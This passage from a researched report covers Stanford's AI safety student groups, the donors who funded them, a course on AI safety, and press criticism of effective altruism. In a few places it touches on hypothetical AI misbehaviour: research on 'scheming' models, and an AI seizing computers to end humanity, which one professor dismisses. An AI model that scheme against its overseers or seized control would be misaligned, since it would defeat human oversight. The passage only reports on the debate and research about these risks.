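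Mukobi had expected to cover food, books, guests' travel and organisers' time with a grant of the usual size from EA funders. He had also hoped to make SAIA part of SERI or the Center for AI Safety, partly to benefit from their reputations. The Post reported that SERI was sponsoring a student group by 2023. It also described a new Open Philanthropy fellowship for the leaders of such groups. The fellowship paid undergraduates up to $80,000 a year and offered up to $100,000 for a group's expenses. The Post didn't report whether Mukobi received one.

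### A regular Stanford class

Paul Edwards, SERI's co-director, told the Post that a new postdoctoral fellow would soon lead an alignment class in the computer science department. He said it would be "a regular Stanford class", not one taught by students or outside experts.

This was very probably CS 120, Introduction to AI Safety. Stanford names Max Lamparth, who was a postdoctoral fellow at SERI, as the course's creator and instructor. But Edwards didn't name the fellow or the course, and it is unclear whether CS 120 started on the schedule he gave, though it was running by autumn 2024.

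CS 120 begins with what "safe AI" means, then turns to reward functions, human preferences and the effects of training data. Later lectures cover interpretability and adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a system misbehave. One of the last lectures is on scalable oversight, or how people could supervise AI systems more advanced than today's. Students take weekly quizzes, review each other's work and complete a final project worth a third of the grade. The project can be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations.

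The course changed somewhat between 2024 and 2025. The Stanford (2024) schedule has two lectures on interpretability and explainability and one on the trouble with treating AI as human. The Stanford (2025) schedule has one lecture on interpretability and adds material on multi-agent systems and mental health. Guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and the research organisation Transluce taught some of the 2025 course. A lecture on what intelligence is and whether it "wants" anything became optional.

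A student who took CS 120 would get a much broader idea of AI safety than one who had read only SAIA's emails about extinction. The course covers fairness and present-day failures, and one lecture is meant to go "beyond the hype". The syllabus also says that white men in rich countries have written much of the work on existential risk and longtermism, and that the instructors deliberately chose readings from a wider range of scholars.

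Lamparth also taught a new course on AI governance in early 2025 with Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science. Edwards was one of the other two instructors. The ten-week course covered copyright, the Chinese company DeepSeek, and regulation in the United States, Europe and China. The last lecture included arguments for and against AI as an existential risk.

The Stanford class closest to SAIA's original concern is *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*, a more advanced course about AI much smarter than people and why it might not do what its operator intends. It leaves out bias, misinformation and deliberate misuse. Students are expected to have taken a graduate-level course in machine learning, so it would be no use to most of the newcomers Mukobi wanted to reach.

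### SAIA and Stanford EA now

Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA) still aims to get students into AI safety careers and build a community at Stanford, and its EA Forum profile lists research as a third aim. The 2022 plan had treated research mainly as something core members could do while preparing for a job. *AI Safety University Organizing* reports that other groups have had mixed results at best with their own research, and organisers generally prefer to send members to outside programmes such as MATS. SAIA's profile doesn't list its courses or leaders, so it is hard to tell how much of Mukobi's original structure remains.

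The Stanford group seems to have survived, though not all such groups have. In 2026, *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring* counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. Its list of schools that need one includes New York University, where the Post had reported a group in 2023, but not Stanford. Its three examples of groups that have become strong sources of talent are those at MIT, Harvard and Berkeley. Mukobi had told the Post that Stanford lagged behind Berkeley and that he wanted to make Stanford a hub for AI safety.

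SAIA and Stanford EA remain separate but sometimes work together on AI safety events and opportunities, according to Stanford EA. Some organisers at other universities suggested a similar compromise, with occasional joint events but communities that develop independently. They worried that EA would put off people curious about AI, and that AI would put off people curious about EA. They voted 9 to 3.5 against holding joint socials or coworking sessions with a campus EA club.

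The split has given Stanford EA some of the room its members wanted for other causes. None of the four programmes on its website is only about AI, although AI safety is still listed first among its example causes. In their manifesto, Stanford EA's members take credit for SERI and MATS but don't mention SAIA.

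## What did the press say about effective altruism at Stanford in 2022 and 2023, and how well does it hold up?

Most press criticism of effective altruism in 2022 and early 2023 was about the movement and its donors, and Stanford came up only in passing. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*, from October 2022, is mainly about longtermism and the billionaires who funded it. In it, Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, complained that a few funders with "a very particular ideology" were, perhaps without noticing, favouring people who spoke their language.

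A month later FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt. Bankman-Fried had pledged his fortune to EA causes. Nitasha Tiku (2022) covered the collapse for the Washington Post in *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny*, and mentioned Stanford once, alongside Oxford, as the kind of college where the movement found bright students. The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru (2022) then argued in WIRED, in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, that EA was driving a race to spread harmful AI systems in the name of safety.

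Bankman-Fried's ties to Stanford were mostly through his family. *Stanford law professors are entangled in Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX mess* (Mathews and Sraders, 2022) reported that he grew up on campus, where both his parents were law professors, and still gave their house as his address a month before FTX collapsed. Another Stanford law professor, David Mills, advised him after the collapse. But Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT when William MacAskill encouraged him to get rich and give the money away. A closer link to Stanford EA is Caroline Ellison, who commented on Alex Richard's 2015 history of the group and later ran Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

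Stanford's student papers had criticised EA too, but for its views on giving. The Stanford Review's *Effective Self-Justification* argued against "earning to give", the advice to take a lucrative job and donate the salary. That advice relied partly on the claim that nonprofit and government workers are easy to replace. The Stanford Daily's *Ethical snake oil* accused the movement of turning moral deliberation into a tidy procedure that spares people guilt. The Review's criticism applies much less now, since the movement has moved away from earning to give.

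### Did donors buy students' attention?

Tiku covered Stanford's AI groups directly in July 2023, in the Post story that also ran in the Anchorage Daily News. Tiku wrote that wealthy technology donors were "recruiting an army of elite college students" to fight rogue AI, and that Open Philanthropy alone had put nearly half a billion dollars into a talent pipeline.

Aaron Gertler, who worked for Open Philanthropy, replied the next day in a comment on Lizka's EA Forum post *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (2023). He accepted the half-billion as a fair figure for Open Philanthropy's total AI spending over eight years, if some of its spending on EA and existential risk counted as AI spending. But he said less than 5 per cent of it had gone to student groups, courses and the like, which is less than $25 million, or about $3 million a year.

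The half-billion may be the sum of two figures that Tiku had reported in November: $255.8 million for reducing risks from advanced AI and $234 million for growing the EA community, which total $489.8 million. If so, it includes money for EA groups whose members may care more about malaria than about AI.

The story's figure of $80,000 a year for undergraduate organisers was also accurate but misleading. Open Philanthropy offered $45,000 to $80,000 to undergraduates who organised full-time in the United States, and less to those who worked fewer hours. Gertler's example of someone who might get the maximum was a student taking a gap year in an expensive city. Under later terms, Open Philanthropy typically paid part-time undergraduates $21 to $27 an hour, and most of its grants were for 15 hours a week or less. At those rates, working 15 hours a week for a 30-week academic year would pay $9,450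 to $12,150.

Gertler also said a typical group's budget was about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for a retreat. That adds up to $7,500, about 7.5% of the $100,000 that Tiku quoted as the maximum for a group's expenses.

But the funder chose that example, and its own terms listed $2,000 to $40,000 as the common range for group expense grants. Some groups got far more. Scott and Wall-Feng reported in the Harvard Crimson article *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* that Open Philanthropy had granted $250,000 to rent and refurbish an office for Harvard's AI safety team for one year, enough to run Gertler's typical group for 33 years. Harvard organisers had also taken students to a retreat at a venue that charged about $5,000 a night, then asked them on a feedback form how uncomfortable the spending had made them.

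In autumn 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.1 million for 116 organisers, an average of nearly $27,000 each. By April 2024 the fellowship had cost about $5.9 million in all, a little over 1 per cent of the half-billion. Open Philanthropy listed Stanford University and Stanford Law School among the places it had supported.

These sums don't show whether the money changed any student's mind. The best evidence of its effects comes from Open Philanthropy's surveys of the organisers it paid. *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, 2024) reports that stipends made organisers more motivated and led them to work longer hours, and that some could not have organised without one. But organisers also reported that other students often took a mildly or moderately negative view of the payments.

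Open Philanthropy therefore stopped offering stipends to new undergraduate applicants after 2024. Eli Rose, who announced the decision, didn't want organisers to have to defend their pay as well as their unconventional ideas. One commenter, Habryka, thought it was a mistake to give up a cost-effective grant to look frugal. Another, David T, replied that an organiser's main job is to attract people to altruism, and that a salary undercuts the appeal. The funder closed its university programme in July 2025, and Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* now directs AI safety groups to another organisation, Kairos.

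Tiku was right that donors had set out to recruit students. Gertler said he hoped students would become safety researchers, and Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, had wanted a pipeline of young people who would push for change inside top companies. Tiku's July story also noted that Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law had co-founded one such company, Anthropic. Jeff Kaufman objected in the EA Forum thread that Karnofsky's blog post explaining the 2016 decision to prioritise AI predated that conflict of interest. This is a fair defence of Karnofsky's motives in 2016, but by 2023 he was helping to run a funder whose recruits might go to work for his relatives.

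### Rogue AI and the harms AI already does

Gebru and other AI ethicists think talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does, such as racist mortgage algorithms and the scraping of artists' work for AI models without payment. "The conversation is just hijacked," Gebru told Tiku. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, answered that these harms deserved a robust response, but that they and the larger risks both arise because AI systems don't behave as their programmers intended. Gertler compared the issue to climate change, saying that worrying about a large rise in sea level doesn't distract anyone from today's extreme weather.

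Levine's answer works better for mortgages than for art. A lender probably doesn't intend its software to discriminate, so alignment research, which tries to make systems do what people want, might help. But it won't help artists when a company trains a model on their pictures without paying them, because the company is getting what it intended.

Levine also pointed out that Open Philanthropy's work on pandemics had seemed theoretical until the coronavirus arrived. That is a good reason not to dismiss a risk just because it hasn't happened recently. It is weaker support for worrying about rogue AI, since pandemics had killed millions of people before 2020 and researchers could study them.

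Two problems with the same cause can still compete for money and attention, but neither side gave Tiku a measurement of that competition. Open Philanthropy's budget is some evidence that funding for AI risk doesn't generally crowd out other causes. By November 2022 the organization had given $728.8 million to global health and development, nearly three times what it had given to reduce risks from AI. But Gebru was talking about the AI field, and global health grants don't help someone whose mortgage application an algorithm has rejected.

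AI does seem to have pushed other causes aside in student groups for a time. Zazie Huml, who ran global health programmes for Harvard's EA group, recalled that the group was "only focused on longtermism and AI" when they joined. Huml nearly left, but found that the group would support people who started their own projects, and later ran a study of lead exposure in poorer countries. Some Stanford EA members had made the same complaint, which was one reason SAIA split off.

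### Forums, experts and "unaligned AI professors"

Paul Edwards, SERI's co-director, noticed that writers on the movement's forums revise their posts in response to comments, which is a bit like peer review. He liked how readable the writing was but thought it lacked the precision that comes from experts vetting an idea. He called the result "a kind of alternate universe" that cut academics out.

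Shazeda Ahmed, whom Tiku also quoted, was studying the same habits with colleagues at Princeton. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) argues that people interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. The researchers looked at web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the forums and takes a job building language models, a path many of SAIA's members would probably recognise. The student then realises that the community behind these decisions increasingly shapes how companies, academics, the media and policymakers think about AI.

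In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that researchers post work without peer review and that others quickly build on it because the subject feels so urgent. This supports Edwards's description, but it isn't entirely separate evidence because Ahmed was also one of Tiku's sources. It also doesn't show that the forum writers are wrong about AI.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives a better idea of the harm the habit does. Some language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. Other critics compare studies of "scheming" AI systems with the ape-language research of 50 years ago, and warn that a tight-knit group of worried researchers may read too much into what a model does. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so this criticism didn't come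 from an outlet hostile to the movement.

The same article makes peer review look less useful than Edwards suggested. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Overworked reviewers increasingly hand papers to ChatGPT. Researchers throughout machine learning, not just those worried about extinction, now post papers online before anybody has reviewed them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes requiring researchers to publish their research materials and disclose the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find faults), which could make outside checks easier without slowing publication.

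Tiku had more direct evidence that Stanford students were avoiding experts. The July story quotes Gabriel Mukobi's plan for SAIA, in which he mentions "reputational hazards" and promises to "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". The story puts a full stop there, but Mukobi's sentence continued. He made an exception for asking professors whether organisers could speak briefly at the start of a class. He also meant the policy to last only "until we can establish a more solid reputation", and perhaps until the divide between alignment researchers and those making AI more capable had narrowed. "Unaligned" seems to have meant professors who didn't think alignment was worth working on.

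The Post should have kept the time limit, because without it a temporary policy looks permanent. But Edwards's criticism holds even with the missing words restored. The exception would let SAIA reach a professor's students without asking what the professor thought of its ideas, and the professors it planned to avoid were among the people most likely to find mistakes in its arguments. Still, a new club might have good reasons not to start by antagonising the faculty. Mukobi also wanted members to publish at mainstream machine-learning conferences, where sceptical experts might well review their work.

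### The cult comparison

The comparison with a cult is the vaguest charge in the July story, and the story offers little evidence for it. Tiku reported that critics find the movement's claims closer to religion than to research, and described the grants, travel and shared workspaces that make it close-knit. Mukobi said he understood the concern when told that some people found the movement cultish. But the story quotes no former member and describes nobody who found it hard to leave. It also mentions that an organisation running free three-day workshops on existential risk for students tells them on its homepage, "You're right to be skeptical of these claims."

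People with experience of similar programmes elsewhere have given better evidence. A former president of Columbia's EA group, who had left the movement by the time they wrote *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, reported that every highly engaged member they knew had converged on AI safety. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, an April 2026 feature in the University of Pennsylvania student magazine 34th Street, includes several more accounts. Samuel Ratnam, who does alignment research, said that the worksheets in a fellowship for high-school students felt like they "indoctrinate you into an ideology". Crystal Lin gave up co-leading the University of Toronto's EA club because of "how instrumental I felt". Another woman, who attended a summer programme in Berkeley, asked the magazine for a pseudonym because she had already faced a backlash for criticising the movement.

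"Pushy" describes most of this evidence better than "cultish" does. A backlash against critics is a bad sign in any group, but Lin disliked the recruiting and quit, which is harder to do in a cult. Most SAIA members could presumably leave by no longer attending discussions, although leaving would be harder for an organiser who lived with other members or relied on a stipend.

SAIA also showed some independence from the movement's leading thinkers. It had been giving away copies of *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that many people in EA treated as essential reading. In January 2023, a message from the 1990s came to light in which Bostrom used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. SAIA then stopped giving the book away. Mukobi, who identifies as biracial, called the message "sus" but blamed Bostrom rather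 than the movement.

Tiku wrote that Bostrom apologised for the slur "but little else". According to Scott and Wall-Feng, Bostrom also wrote that the old message did not represent his views, then or now, but he did not rule out genetic differences in intelligence between races. Kaufman thought the episode wasn't really relevant to the story. It seems relevant to whether students could turn against one of the movement's heroes, and Stanford students did, at least when it came to handing out his book.

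### Edwards, Luby and the forecasts of 2023

SERI's two directors disagreed about how much to worry about AI. Edwards had expected students in their course on human extinction to be concerned about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, which he called "ultraserious". But he found that some were more worried that AI would become as smart as people and destroy humanity. He still thought climate change was a bigger threat than rogue AI, although because of ChatGPT he had come to believe there should be room to think about AI safety.

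Stephen Luby seemed more convinced than Edwards. He had changed the order of his AI lessons to help students see the risks as imminent, and he said nobody needed to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns. Neither man was a machine-learning researcher, though Edwards had written his first book on AI's military origins.

Readers on the EA Forum disagreed about how supportive the story was of this argument. Nathan Young found its tone "pretty supportive". Kaufman placed it about 40 per cent of the way from unsupportive to supportive, partly because Tiku called the students' fear "purely hypothetical". He pointed out that anything else that might wipe out humanity is hypothetical too.

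Edwards had also dismissed the idea that AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity. "Not happening," he said, because there were too many humans in the loop and would be for 20 or 30 years. That period won't end until at least 2043, so it's too early to call him wrong, but his reason looks weaker than it did. By April 2026, according to 34th Street Magazine, people were using AI agents that could run commands on their computers, send emails and build entire apps. Someone who lets an agent do this may look only at the finished work. These agents are still a long way from seizing the world's computers, so Edwards could prove right about the outcome even if people stop checking each step.

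The magazine also reports that even forecasters sceptical of AI risk gave a 7.6 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered killing more than half of humanity, but also a severe fall in the world's average happiness. Three years after Tiku's story, the president of Penn's EA club, a student recruiter, was still overstating the evidence for AI risk. He described the forecast as a one-in-13 chance of half of everybody dying, which leaves out the fall in happiness.

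Mukobi predicted that AI risk could be a dinner-table topic by the end of 2023, like climate change or the war in Ukraine. It's hard to know whether it was, but he was right about the direction. Ahmed and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the risk regularly appeared in the news and that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic were turning to the AI safety community for solutions. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of the field as they might be of someone recruiting for a religion. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic". Applications to MATS, the training programme that began at SERI, have risen about twentyfold in three years.
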